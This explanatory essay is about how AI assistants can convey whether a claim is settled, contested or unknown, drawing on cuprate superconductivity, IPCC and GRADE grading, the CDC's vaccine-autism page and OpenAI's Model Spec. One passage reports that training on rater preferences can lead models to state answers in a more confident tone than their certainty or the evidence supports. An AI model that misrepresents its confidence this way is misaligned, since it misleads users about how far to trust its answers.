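# How AI assistants can signal whether a claim is settled, contested or unknown

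## What do "settled", "contested" and "unknown" mean?

When an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude makes a factual claim, its wording also conveys how well established the claim is. Researchers call this the claim's epistemic status. Encyclopedias and textbooks convey it with phrases like "most historians accept" or "the cause remains unclear", and readers use these phrases to decide how far to trust what they read. An assistant can also convey status by naming sources or by declining to answer. It can misstate a claim's status even when the claim is true.

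Suppose someone asks why cuprates, a family of crystals with layers of copper and oxygen, carry electric current without resistance at far higher temperatures than ordinary superconductors can. An assistant would convey the status correctly by saying that physicists have argued about the mechanism since 1986, that one leading proposal is a quantum effect called superexchange, and that a 2022 experiment strengthened the case for it without ending the argument. Saying that superexchange is the cause would overstate how settled the question is, while saying that nobody has any idea and one theory is as good as another would understate it.

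The overstated reply may turn out to be true, but it would still mislead a student looking for an open problem or a company deciding whether to fund new materials based on the theory. The understated reply leaves out forty years of evidence.

### The three labels

A claim is *settled* when strong evidence supports it and nearly everyone who studies the question accepts it. As of December 2026, for example, it is settled that humans caused recent global warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, called the human influence unequivocal in 2021. Settled claims can still turn out to be wrong, because the label describes current evidence and expert judgment.

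A claim is *unknown* when nobody has established it yet, as is often the case with early medical findings. For example, three small trials of a migraine supplement might together give 45 patients the supplement and 45 a placebo, with 27 improving on the supplement (60%) and 18 on the placebo (40%). With so few patients, the usual 95% margin of error around that difference of 20 percentage points runs from about zero to about 40 points. If other researchers ran similar trials, found no effect and never published, the true effect probably lies towards the low end. Saying either "this supplement relieves migraine" or "this supplement does not work" would be *false certainty*, the presentation of a contested or unknown claim as settled. An assistant has to check the status of a real finding like this each time, because one large trial can change it.

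A claim is *contested* when people who know the evidence disagree about it. Claims about the mechanism of high-temperature superconductivity are contested, even though journalists have reported at least twice that the problem was solved.

In a superconductor, electrons overcome their mutual repulsion and form pairs. Vibrations of the atoms bind the pairs in ordinary metals, but most theorists think something else is mainly responsible in cuprates. Within months of the discovery of cuprate superconductors in 1986, the physicist Philip Anderson proposed superexchange. In this process, electrons lower their energy by hopping between atoms, which favours neighbours with opposite magnetic orientations and keeps them close enough together to pair. Quanta Magazine's *High-Temperature Superconductivity Understood at Last* (2022) described a test of this idea by a group under Séamus Davis at Oxford.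 The group chose a crystal with naturally wavy layers, where the energy needed for hopping varies from place to place, and mapped both that energy and the density of electron pairs. Pairs were denser where hopping took less energy, and the relation closely matched a numerical prediction from the year before. According to the article, the experiment had revealed the cause "to nearly everyone's satisfaction". Much further down, the article reported a caution from Ali Yazdani of Princeton and others that the two quantities might vary together for some other reason.

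Physicists still disagree four years later. In *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors*, Bathinda (2026) describes three schools of thought, one attributing pairing to magnetic fluctuations, one to repulsion between electrons alone, and one to superexchange. Bathinda calls the 2022 experiment an important step but leaves open whether physicists will accept it as the solution. A month later, *Cooper Pairing Mediated by Onsite Exchange* (2026) proposed another mechanism and noted that there had been no consensus since 1986. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the literature among nine candidate mechanisms, and they also describe broad consensus as elusive.

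On 27 October 2026, Engineers Online published a Dutch trade-press report titled *Het mysterie van hoge-temperatuur-supergeleiding ontrafeld* ("The mystery of high-temperature superconductivity unravelled"). Its summary claims much less than the headline, limiting the finding to one family of materials and describing an explanation for all families as a large step closer. *Roadmap on Nanoscale Superconductivity for Quantum Technologies* (Dobrovolskiy, Suderow and colleagues, 2026) still calls the cuprate mechanism debated. The roadmap appeared online in November, but its abstract treats 2025 as the current year, so it probably does not account for the October result. "Contested" is still the better label for the general question in December 2026, though by a smaller margin than in the summer. An assistant whose training data end in September would not know of the new claim unless it searched.

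These labels apply to individual claims, and a single topic can include claims of all three kinds. In the best-verified crystals of one cuprate family, the maximum superconducting temperature rises steadily as the number of copper-oxide layers goes from one to three. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat that comparison as reliable in *A layer-number perspective on high-temperature superconductivity in the BSCCO family*. Nobody has yet established what each layer contributes to the superconductivity. An assistant that labels the whole topic "controversial" fails to tell the reader which part physicists agree on.

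### The state of knowledge and the model's confidence

The labels describe what a field has established, while *model confidence* is the probability a model gives, openly or internally, to its own answer being right. A language model computes a probability for each fragment of text it might produce next. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers estimate a model's confidence from those probabilities, or from how much its answers vary when they ask it the same question repeatedly.

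*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence, about eighty are correct. Measuring calibration requires questions with known answers. Contested questions, such as what causes superconductivity in cuprates, have no agreed answer, so a good calibration score on quiz questions doesn't show how the model will handle them.

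A small computing task shows how the two scales can differ. MD5 is a procedure that turns any text into a string of 32 characters, called a hash, and the slightest change to the text produces a quite different string. Anyone with a computer can find the MD5 hash of "gremlin" in under a second, and no one disputes the result. A model that answers from memory has almost no chance of getting it right, although it may well reproduce the hash of "hello", which programming tutorials repeat. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, uses both examples. MD5 takes 64 steps of simple arithmetic on a short text, so a model with room for long written working might manage without a tool. With a tool that runs code, the model can answer both. The tool changes what the model can justifiably be confident about, but not the state of human knowledge.

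A model can also give a claim a higher probability than the evidence supports. If hundreds of web pages repeat that the migraine supplement works, a model trained on them may rate the claim as very likely even though the evidence is still only three small trials.

The table crosses the two scales. Confidence here means justified confidence in the whole answer, including what it conveys about status.

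| State of knowledge | Model has good grounds for confidence | Model lacks good grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Human cause of recent warming: state it plainly. | MD5 hash of "gremlin", without tools: explain that the answer exists, that the model cannot supply it reliably, and how to compute it. |
| Contested | Cuprate mechanism: state firmly that physicists disagree, and set out the main positions. | Cuprate mechanism, when the model's information may be out of date: give the last known state of the dispute with its date, or search. |
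| Unknown | Migraine supplement, when the model has the trials to hand: state firmly that nobody knows yet, and why. | A supplement absent from the training data: explain that the model cannot tell whether anyone has studied it, or search. |

The distinction is easiest to miss in the left-hand column. A model can be 95% confident that physicists disagree about the mechanism and much less confident in any one mechanism. "I think physicists may disagree about this" would then be a poor answer, because it expresses doubt about the disagreement instead of the mechanism.

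Readers see a model's wording but not its internal probabilities, and the wording may not match either scale. Ghafouri and colleagues had people rate how assertive 800 texts sounded, built an automatic measure from the ratings, and compared assertiveness with internal certainty when a model judged the truth of political statements. When internal certainty was low, the model's explanations sounded far more certain than they should have. The tests used models of the GPT-4 generation, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the method shows that researchers can measure the assertiveness of a model's wording separately from its internal certainty.

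### Disputes over evidence, values and words

People can contest a claim for different reasons, so an assistant that says only "this is debated" doesn't tell the reader which reason applies.

The cuprate dispute is mainly over evidence, so better evidence could end it. Yazdani suggested to Quanta Magazine that researchers test the superexchange theory by using it to engineer materials that superconduct at higher temperatures. Success would strongly support the theory, but failure would be weaker evidence against it, because superexchange might only produce superconductivity up to a certain temperature.

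Two people could agree on every fact about how euthanasia laws work in practice and still disagree about whether euthanasia should be legal, because they weigh autonomy and the protection of life differently. OpenAI's rules for its models distinguish moral questions like this one from factual ones. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the models should give the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, they should generally supply context without taking a stance, but they should plainly say that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong.

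Many questions involve both facts and values. Whether to raise taxes on the wealthy depends partly on how much investment would leave the country, which economists can study. It also depends on how much growth a person would give up for a more equal distribution, which economists cannot settle for anyone. Calling the whole question a matter of opinion hides the part that research can inform, while calling it technical hides the value judgment.

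Other disputes are about the meaning of a word. Biologists agree that viruses carry genes, evolve, and need a host cell to reproduce. Whether viruses are "alive" depends mostly on what one means by the word. A rough test is to restate the dispute without the word and see whether the two sides still predict different things. If they don't, the assistant should explain the two meanings instead of describing two opposing sides.

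A disagreement can also be partly verbal and partly factual. Quanta Magazine described superexchange as the "glue" that binds electron pairs. Anderson, who proposed the theory, rejected the word. In passages that Bathinda quotes, he argued that no "bosonic glue", meaning a slow wave that one electron sets off and another responds to, properly describes superexchange. Part of that disagreement is about how electrons behave, and part is about how widely to use "glue". An assistant that listed "glue" and "no glue" as rival theories would present the popular account and Anderson's as competitors, even though both describe superexchange.

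Political controversy is a poor guide to whether a claim is contested, because a claim counts as contested only if people who know the evidence dispute it. Politicians and voters in many countries argue about whether humans are warming the planet, but opinion polls and parliamentary votes don't measure disagreement among experts. Physicists have disagreed for four decades about how cuprates superconduct, although no political party has a position on the question. Part of the confusion arises because people who dislike a policy have a motive to dispute the science behind it. Informed people do disagree about how fast a country should cut its emissions, which depends on costs, forecasts and ideas of fairness as well as on climate science.

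An assistant that treats the science as contested because the policy is contested creates *false balance*, presenting a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as comparably credible. OpenAI warns its models against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. Experts can share a political leaning or a financial interest, so their agreement alone is not enough to settle a question. The definition of "settled" requires strong evidence as well as wide acceptance.

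### Signals of status, and how training shapes them

Assistants signal a claim's status mainly through hedging, source attribution and abstention. A *hedge* is wording that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". *Source attribution* names a source for the claim, which a reader can check. *Abstention* means declining to answer because the model lacks the information or because nobody has it.

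Hedges and abstentions often don't show which of the two scales they refer to. "It might be superexchange" could reflect a gap in the model's training or a split among physicists. "I don't know" leaves the reader unsure whether to look elsewhere or give up. The sample phrases for uncertainty in OpenAI's 2025 rules include "I think", "I'm not sure" and "If my information is up to date", all of which concern the assistant's own position rather than disagreement among experts. The rules deal with disagreement in a separate passage on objectivity. Attribution helps because a statement such as "Bathinda, writing in 2026, counts three schools" is about the field, and a reader can check it.

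How a model uses these signals depends on its training. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, from which it learns facts and the tone in which people state them, including the overconfident tone of some headlines. They then train it on example answers so that it responds to questions instead of continuing a passage. Next, *raters*, who may be people or other models, score or compare answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer the raters would prefer. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher on the reward model. Where a program can check the result, as with arithmetic or computer code, developers can base the reward on that check.

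Raters' preferences can cause a model's wording to misrepresent its confidence. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research suggesting that training on human feedback can reward a confident tone whether or not the facts are right. For example, a rater who knows little physics may well prefer a crisp answer that superexchange causes superconductivity in cuprates to a longer, more accurate one, and there is no automatic check on the mechanism to correct that preference.

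## Who decides that a claim is settled?

No single body decides that a claim is settled. Climate scientists, medical reviewers and Wikipedia's volunteer editors each have rules for grading claims, and an assistant can use their grades or imitate their methods. Because the three groups measure different things, a claim can get a top grade from one and a middling grade from another.

### How three communities grade claims

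*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out how author teams at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rate their findings. A team rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence increases with both ratings, and the team expresses it in five steps from "very low" to "very high". If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports those two ratings and gives no confidence level. If the evidence is overwhelming, the team can drop the qualifiers and state the finding as a fact, as IPCC authors did in 2021 with the human influence on the climate.

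When authors can estimate a probability, they use likelihood terms. "Virtually certain" means 99–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "likely" 66–100% and "about as likely as not" 33–66%, with matching terms for unlikely outcomes. Readers often misjudge the probabilities these terms represent.

Likelihood and confidence are separate scales. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with very high confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. Similarly, when an assistant answers "50-50", the reader can't tell whether the chance is well measured or the assistant doesn't know.

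The 2010 scheme is still in use, and the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop briefing that the panel has not endorsed, cites no newer one. The scheme has had critics for years. *Confident, likely, or both?* notes complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. Miersch, Lamb, Mastrandrea and colleagues, in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, add that confidence levels often come from expert judgement rather than a process others could repeat.

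Politics also affects the last step. Scientists choose the confidence levels in IPCC reports, but 195 governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the panel's graded language, describes how that language is used as a diplomatic tool during approval. Governments almost always decide by consensus, which probably makes the summary more cautious than the scientists would make it on their own.

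Medical reviewers mostly use a scheme called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low, so a drug can have high-certainty evidence on pain and low-certainty evidence on deaths. "High" means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means the true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate.

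Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies, in which researchers compare groups without assigning the treatment, usually start at low. Reviewers then mark the evidence down for any of five problems:

- risk of bias, when the studies have flaws in their design or conduct
- inconsistency, when their results conflict
- indirectness, when they tested different patients or outcomes from the ones in question
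- imprecision, when they included too few people
- publication bias, when studies with disappointing results probably never appeared

Under GRADE, the three small trials of a migraine supplement would get a lower rating for imprecision and perhaps for publication bias. Doctors' opinions of the supplement would not affect the rating, because agreement among experts is not one of the criteria.

Wikipedia's editors judge whether a claim is settled almost entirely by how widely reliable published sources accept it. Under their rule of due weight, an article covers each view in proportion to its prominence in those sources. Editors state as fact what nearly all the sources accept, attribute significant minority views to the people who hold them, and leave out the views of tiny minorities except in articles about those views. A view's popularity with the public doesn't count, and evidence matters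 only indirectly, when editors judge which sources are reliable.

### One claim under three schemes

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), in a paper that the journal later retracted. The American Academy of Pediatrics counts more than 40 high-quality studies of vaccines and autism since then, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, according to NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025). The table applies the schemes to the claim that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism, with the migraine supplement for comparison.

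| Scheme | What people grade | "The MMR vaccine does not cause autism" | "This supplement relieves migraine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Evidence and agreement, separately | Robust evidence, high agreement: state it as a fact | Limited evidence: probably give no confidence level |
| GRADE | Certainty of the evidence on an effect | Probably moderate or low, because the studies are observational | Low or very low |
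| Due weight | Share of reliable sources that hold the view | State it as a fact | Leave it out until a review article covers it |

The schemes agree fairly well about the supplement but not about the vaccine. It would be unethical to withhold the MMR vaccine at random from enough children to detect a small difference in autism, so the evidence is mostly observational and starts with a low rating. Reviewers can raise the rating when studies show a very large effect, but not when they show no effect. The rating may therefore stay in the middle of the scale however many children researchers follow. By contrast, in March 2026 Wikipedia's article *Vaccines and autism* described mercury compounds in vaccines as "definitively ruled out" as a cause of autism.

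An assistant could mislead people by copying a GRADE label. A parent who reads that there is "moderate-certainty evidence" against a link may well conclude that there is a fair chance of one. The reviewer means only that studies of this kind could contain hidden errors. The assistant should put the label into plain words, for example by saying that many large studies have found no link and that nearly all specialists accept the result.

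The IPCC's grid is the best fit for sorting claims into settled, contested and unknown because it rates evidence and agreement separately. Robust evidence with high agreement corresponds to "settled". Limited evidence usually means "unknown", and substantial evidence with low agreement, as with superconductivity in cuprates, means "contested". GRADE can't distinguish "unknown" from "contested" because reviewers don't record whether experts disagree. In *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, Miersch and Minx propose combining the two schemes because they think assessments of climate solutions often fall well short of the standards in health research.

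### How often is medical evidence strong?

Very few medical claims get the top GRADE rating. In *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022) randomly sampled 35% of the reviews published between January 2008 and March 2021 by Cochrane, an international network of medical reviewers. They found 1,567 interventions that researchers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care and that reviewers had rated with GRADE, and they looked at the first main outcome in the review for each.

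Only 158 of the 1,567 (10.1%) had high-quality evidence on that outcome. Of those, 87 (5.6% of the whole sample) also had a statistically significant benefit and a favourable verdict from the reviewers. Another 31 had high-quality evidence on some other main outcome. For the rest, the best rating on any outcome was moderate (30.1% of the whole sample), low (34.0%) or very low (23.8%).

Most of the treatments in the 94% lack high-quality evidence either way, and many with moderate ratings probably do work, so the figure doesn't show that 94% of treatments are ineffective. The result also depends on how strict the standard is. Howick and colleagues cite a 2007 study of 1,016 Cochrane reviews that counted 56% of interventions as likely to be beneficial, though they object that nobody had validated its scale.

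The sample may also make the evidence for medical treatments look weaker than it is. Reviewers tend to pick questions that are still open, rather than settled ones such as whether insulin works for type 1 diabetes. The share with strong evidence could be higher among the treatments doctors prescribe every day. Still, an assistant with no other information about a treatment should expect the evidence to be moderate at best and check before saying flatly that the treatment works.

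Claims about safety need even more care. The reviews gave figures on harms for only 577 of the interventions, and 33 of those had high-quality evidence. If a review lists no side effects, an assistant shouldn't tell the user that the treatment is safe, because researchers may not have measured harms properly.

### Should an assistant defer to experts?

Most claims that people ask about have no formal grade. A common view is that an assistant should then go along with the experts, and the argument for it has three premises:

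1. Experts on a question know more about it than other people do.
2. They reach their views at least partly independently, so their agreement is better evidence than one expert's opinion.
3. The assistant can't do better by weighing the evidence itself.

If all of these hold, the assistant should adopt what nearly all experts accept as its own best estimate and state it plainly.

It is hard to dispute that experts know more about their own field, partly because much of what they know isn't written down. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that scientists learn through long face-to-face contact with colleagues which papers to ignore. They tested this kind of knowledge by asking several models to write up a fictitious discovery by LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves. The supposed source was a black hole of 1,000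 solar masses paired with a neutron star of 10. Neutron stars can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two models noticed the error. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a pair. Models have improved a great deal since, so newer ones may catch both errors. Collins and colleagues concede that models usually give mainstream answers in technical subjects, because most science on the web is mainstream. They worry more about people who deliberately feed a model fringe papers.

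But experts often agree on things outside their competence. Epidemiologists may agree both that closing schools slows an epidemic and that governments should close them. It makes sense to defer to them on the effect on infections, but they have no special authority on how to weigh that effect against what children lose by staying at home. An assistant can avoid this problem by asking which part of the claim the experts' methods can test.

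Deciding who the experts are can be just as hard. Homeopaths specialise in homeopathy, and nearly all of them believe it works. If an assistant counted only their views, it would call the claim settled. A reasonable approach is to also count people in neighbouring fields whose methods bear on the question, such as pharmacologists and trial statisticians, and to require evidence that outsiders can check. The assistant or its developer still has to use some judgement, and I see no rule for choosing experts that would avoid this.

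Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they didn't copy one another. Suppose nine experts each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, and in the rare cases where all nine agree, they are right more than 99.9% of the time. If eight follow a senior colleague, all nine agree every time and are right only 70% of the time. Someone who sees only nine matching opinions can't tell whether the experts judged independently.

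Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stick too closely to earlier estimates. They suggest that each author write down an assessment before any discussion. An assistant can't check whether experts did this, but it can check whether different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. Thermometers, ocean measurements and shrinking glaciers all show warming, and an error in one would not carry over to the others, so their agreement can partly make up for experts' influence on each other.

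Past reversals are the best-known objection to deference. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea until studies of the ocean floor won them over in the 1960s. An assistant that went by acceptance alone would have called fixed continents settled in 1940, but "contested" would have been the better label because the evidence was much weaker than the level of acceptance suggested. Geologists had good objections to the forces Wegener proposed, but their own explanation for matching fossils on both sides of the Atlantic relied on land bridges that had supposedly sunk.

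Medicine has had deadlier reversals. Howick and colleagues describe how doctors widely prescribed heart attack patients drugs for irregular heartbeat, expecting them to save lives, until a placebo-controlled trial found that the drugs increased deaths. Experts also recommended putting babies to sleep on their stomachs to keep them from choking on vomit, until large studies found that it raised the risk of sudden infant death. In both cases, experts had agreed on a plausible theory without good evidence about the outcome.

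A deferential assistant would have passed on the advice about babies, while a better one would have added that the advice came from a theory about choking and that nobody had shown it saved lives. Most parents would probably have followed their doctor anyway, so the extra sentence might have protected few babies, but researchers would have learned from it what to test. These cases don't justify distrusting experts in general, because people remember Wegener and forget the many challengers who were wrong.

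The premise that an assistant can't do better than the experts has weakened most. The IPCC briefing lists assigning confidence levels and resolving scientific disagreements among the things AI cannot do, and attributes these limits to how the systems work rather than to their current stage of development. This claim is too sweeping for December 2026. AI systems now solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and when a program can check the proof, nobody has to trust the model or the specialists.

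Few other questions come with such a check. Better reasoning may help a model find a flaw in a medical study, but it can't replace a trial that nobody has run. A research system that works on one problem for days also differs from an assistant that answers in seconds. Because a popular assistant gives similar answers to millions of people, its error would spread much further than one scientist's if it wrongly departed from expert opinion.

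Even a model that outperforms the experts should report their position accurately. If it disagrees, it can say that most specialists accept one view and explain why its own reading of the evidence favours another. Where a field is split, there is no consensus to defer to. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lack of consensus on high-temperature superconductivity to knowledge that is scattered across a vast literature and constantly revised, rather than to a shortage of data.

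### When an authority changes its position

Deferring to authorities gets harder when an official body contradicts the experts it used to speak for. The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism on 19 November 2025. In the new text of the page, *Autism and Vaccines*, the agency calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" because, it says, studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines contribute to autism.

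The CDC left the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", at the top of the new text and added an asterisk. IFLScience's *Under RFK Jr, CDC Turns Against Scientific Consensus on Autism and Vaccines* quoted the accompanying note, which explained that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had reportedly promised Cassidy not to alter the page's language in return for a vote. The agency changed the page again in July 2026, but *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported that the page still called the heading's claim not evidence-based. That wording was still there in September.

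Scientific and medical bodies rejected the change almost at once. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, told reporters that the studies clearly showed no link. AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025), issued by a group of national organisations, called the new wording false and pointed to dozens of high-quality studies. The World Health Organization reviewed research published through 2025 and also concluded that the most rigorous studies do not support a causal link. Kennedy's department had meanwhile begun its own assessment of the causes of autism. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported in August 2026 that this research had yet to produce evidence linking vaccines to autism.

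The CDC's argument relies on a standard that no study could meet. Suppose researchers compared 500,000 vaccinated children with 500,000 unvaccinated ones and found that 2% of each group were autistic. The 95% margin of error around the difference would be about 0.055 percentage points. The study could therefore exclude an effect larger than about 1 child in 1,800, but not an effect of 1 in a million. Including more children would shrink the margin but never eliminate it. If "not ruled out" were enough to make a claim unsettled, nobody could say that a food or medicine doesn't cause a particular disease.

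Researchers have studied the MMR vaccine and thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, more thoroughly than some other infant vaccines. An assistant can say so if someone asks about a particular vaccine, but having fewer direct studies of a vaccine is not evidence that it causes autism.

Without new studies, the CDC's change would give reviewers using GRADE no reason to alter a rating. Authors using the IPCC's grid would leave the evidence at "robust" and could hardly justify lowering "high agreement" because of one agency. Wikipedia's editors rely on what reliable sources publish, so they would have to decide whether the CDC was still a reliable source on this subject.

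An assistant that always followed the CDC would have reversed its answer overnight, although the evidence was the same as the day before. Naming one official source does keep the answer short, let the user check it, and spare the developer from choosing among experts. It is also the right method when the question is about the authority itself, such as which vaccines the CDC recommends at twelve months. But while an agency can decide what it recommends, it can't settle by decision whether a vaccine causes autism.

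For the factual question, an assistant does better reporting who holds which view and why. It could say that vaccines do not cause autism, that dozens of studies covering millions of people have found no link, and that paediatricians' and autism organisations accept this result. It could then add that the CDC has disputed this since November 2025, arguing that studies have not ruled out a link, and that the health department's own research had not found one by August 2026. If the assistant opened with "the CDC and paediatricians disagree" instead, it would be accurate but would make a settled claim sound contested.

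## What do developers and governments ask assistants to do?

Whether an assistant answers the vaccine question that way depends partly on its developer's instructions. Several developers publish a model specification, or model spec, which describes how they want their models to behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing one. Each company has therefore made its own rules for what a model should do when experts disagree or nobody knows the answer, and the US government has added conditions for the models its agencies buy.

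These documents are evidence of what a company wants its models to do, but the models may behave differently. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow its spec.

### OpenAI's 2026 revisions

OpenAI has published eight versions of its Model Spec since May 2024. The latest, dated 29 October 2026, groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty bears most directly on signalling whether a claim is settled, contested or unknown. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of.

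OpenAI kept its rule that models should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they want to hear. This matters more now that assistants remember earlier chats. If a user has complained about vaccines for months and then asks whether vaccines cause autism, the model could use that history to decide what to explain first, but the answer should still be no.

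OpenAI dropped most of its guidance on style when it revised its Model Spec. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new text with the previous one, says the deletions include instructions to be warm and to use a particular text format. The revision also removed the top-level heading "Seek the truth together", which had covered objectivity and uncertainty. A new rule on human oversight states that the model's judgement can be wrong even when the model is confident. The rule is about accepting correction from people in charge and doesn't tell the model to hedge its factual answers.

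A smaller revision on 18 August may have affected ordinary answers more. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The question "Why do vaccines cause autism?" has a false premise, while "Why does superexchange make cuprates superconduct?" has a contested one, which a model could easily let pass because it may be true.

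In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The detailed rules described next come from the October 2025 version, and OpenAI may have reworded some of them since.

### How OpenAI's models should weigh competing views

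When a topic has several perspectives, OpenAI wants its models to describe the significant ones fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". This resembles Wikipedia's due weight rule, except that the model has to assess the evidence for each view as well as how widely it is accepted.

Acceptance and evidence usually agree, but OpenAI doesn't say which should take priority when they don't. In 1940, an assistant that went by acceptance would have given Wegener's theory of continental drift one sentence, while one that went by evidence might have given it half the answer. OpenAI also doesn't say whether acceptance by the public counts or only acceptance by experts, though its emphasis on reliable sources suggests that it means experts.

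The warning against false neutrality covers questions with no moral ambiguity or no valid opposing view, which the model should answer directly and without excessive qualifications. OpenAI's examples include whether tall people should be allowed to play sports and whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, where the right one-word answer is "Yes". Mowshowitz's complaint applies to these older examples too. Hardly anyone needs help answering the question about tall people. It is harder to decide whether an opposing view is valid when a senator, a health agency or a few professors hold it.

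Even on settled questions, OpenAI lets a model explain that a theory has no supporting evidence, but asks it not to issue blanket condemnations or try to persuade the user. For example, a model could tell a worried parent what the vaccine studies found, then leave the decision to them.

OpenAI says its models should take no stance on most moral questions, because forming opinions is part of a person's autonomy and an assistant should help humanity without shaping it. The company concedes that people may object when a model stays neutral on something they consider plainly wrong. It makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations, so someone at OpenAI has to decide which moral questions are settled. That decision is easy for slavery, but people who think abortion or meat-eating violates fundamental rights would extend the exception to those too.

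Guidance is weaker for questions that mix facts and values. OpenAI's example of a good answer on taxing the wealthy gives the case for (revenue, fairness) and the case against (less investment, money leaving the country), then says that the decision involves values. It leaves out that economists have tried to measure how much investment falls or how many rich people move.

OpenAI also gives each rule a level of authority, which determines what can override it. Objectivity is a "user" rule, so a user or developer can override it, but only explicitly. Expressing uncertainty is a "guideline", the weakest level, which context alone can override. An assistant asked for a short, punchy advertisement could therefore drop the hedges from a claim about a migraine supplement even if nobody told it to, although OpenAI's separate rules against misleading people should prevent the worst results.

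### When OpenAI's models should express doubt

OpenAI's rule of thumb is to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The model should be more explicit when it is less sure and when a mistake would have worse consequences for the user. Someone who is just curious about the migraine supplement may need to hear only that the evidence is thin, but someone planning to replace a prescribed drug with it should hear how small the trials were and that the apparent benefit could be mostly chance.

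This rule puts the effort where errors do most damage, and it spares people a disclaimer on every sentence. But many questions lead to no action. A reader who asks how cuprates superconduct will probably do nothing with the answer, so a strict reading of the rule gives little reason to mention that physicists disagree. The reader would still end up with a false belief about physics.

OpenAI lists five causes of uncertainty:

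- gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning
- information that has gone out of date
- ambiguity about what the user wants
- limits in the world itself, as with private information or what would have happened if history had gone differently
- predictions about the future

The list omits disagreement among experts. It also omits questions that researchers could answer but haven't yet, because the fourth cause covers only what nobody can definitively answer. The cuprate mechanism and the migraine supplement don't fit comfortably under any of the causes. A model that learned about doubt only from this list might treat both as gaps in its own knowledge.

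In one of OpenAI's examples, a model asked for the population of Paraguay should search the web and answer that it was approximately 6,972,807 in January 2025, based on United Nations data. OpenAI marks the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 as wrong because it is probably out of date. But the two figures differ by about 860,000 people, or 14%, and Paraguay's population grows by roughly 1% a year. Two years of growth can't explain most of that gap, so the two estimates must conflict. A better answer would say so and give both figures, rounded. OpenAI recommends rounding uncertain quantities in another example, where the model should answer that 100–150 species of large animals died out in the last ice age, rather than 127.

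OpenAI asks its models to express doubt in ordinary words by default, such as "I think" or "it might be", and to give percentages only if someone asks. Percentages can suggest a precision that the model doesn't have, and most people don't talk that way. But OpenAI doesn't attach a range of probabilities to "I think", as the IPCC does to "likely", so the phrase could mean anything from a slight leaning to near certainty.

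OpenAI also ranks possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

OpenAI adds that this is not a reason for models to hide their uncertainty, and that they should reduce it where they can by reasoning further or using tools. The ranking doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another, so a developer still has to choose how heavily to penalise a wrong guess during training.

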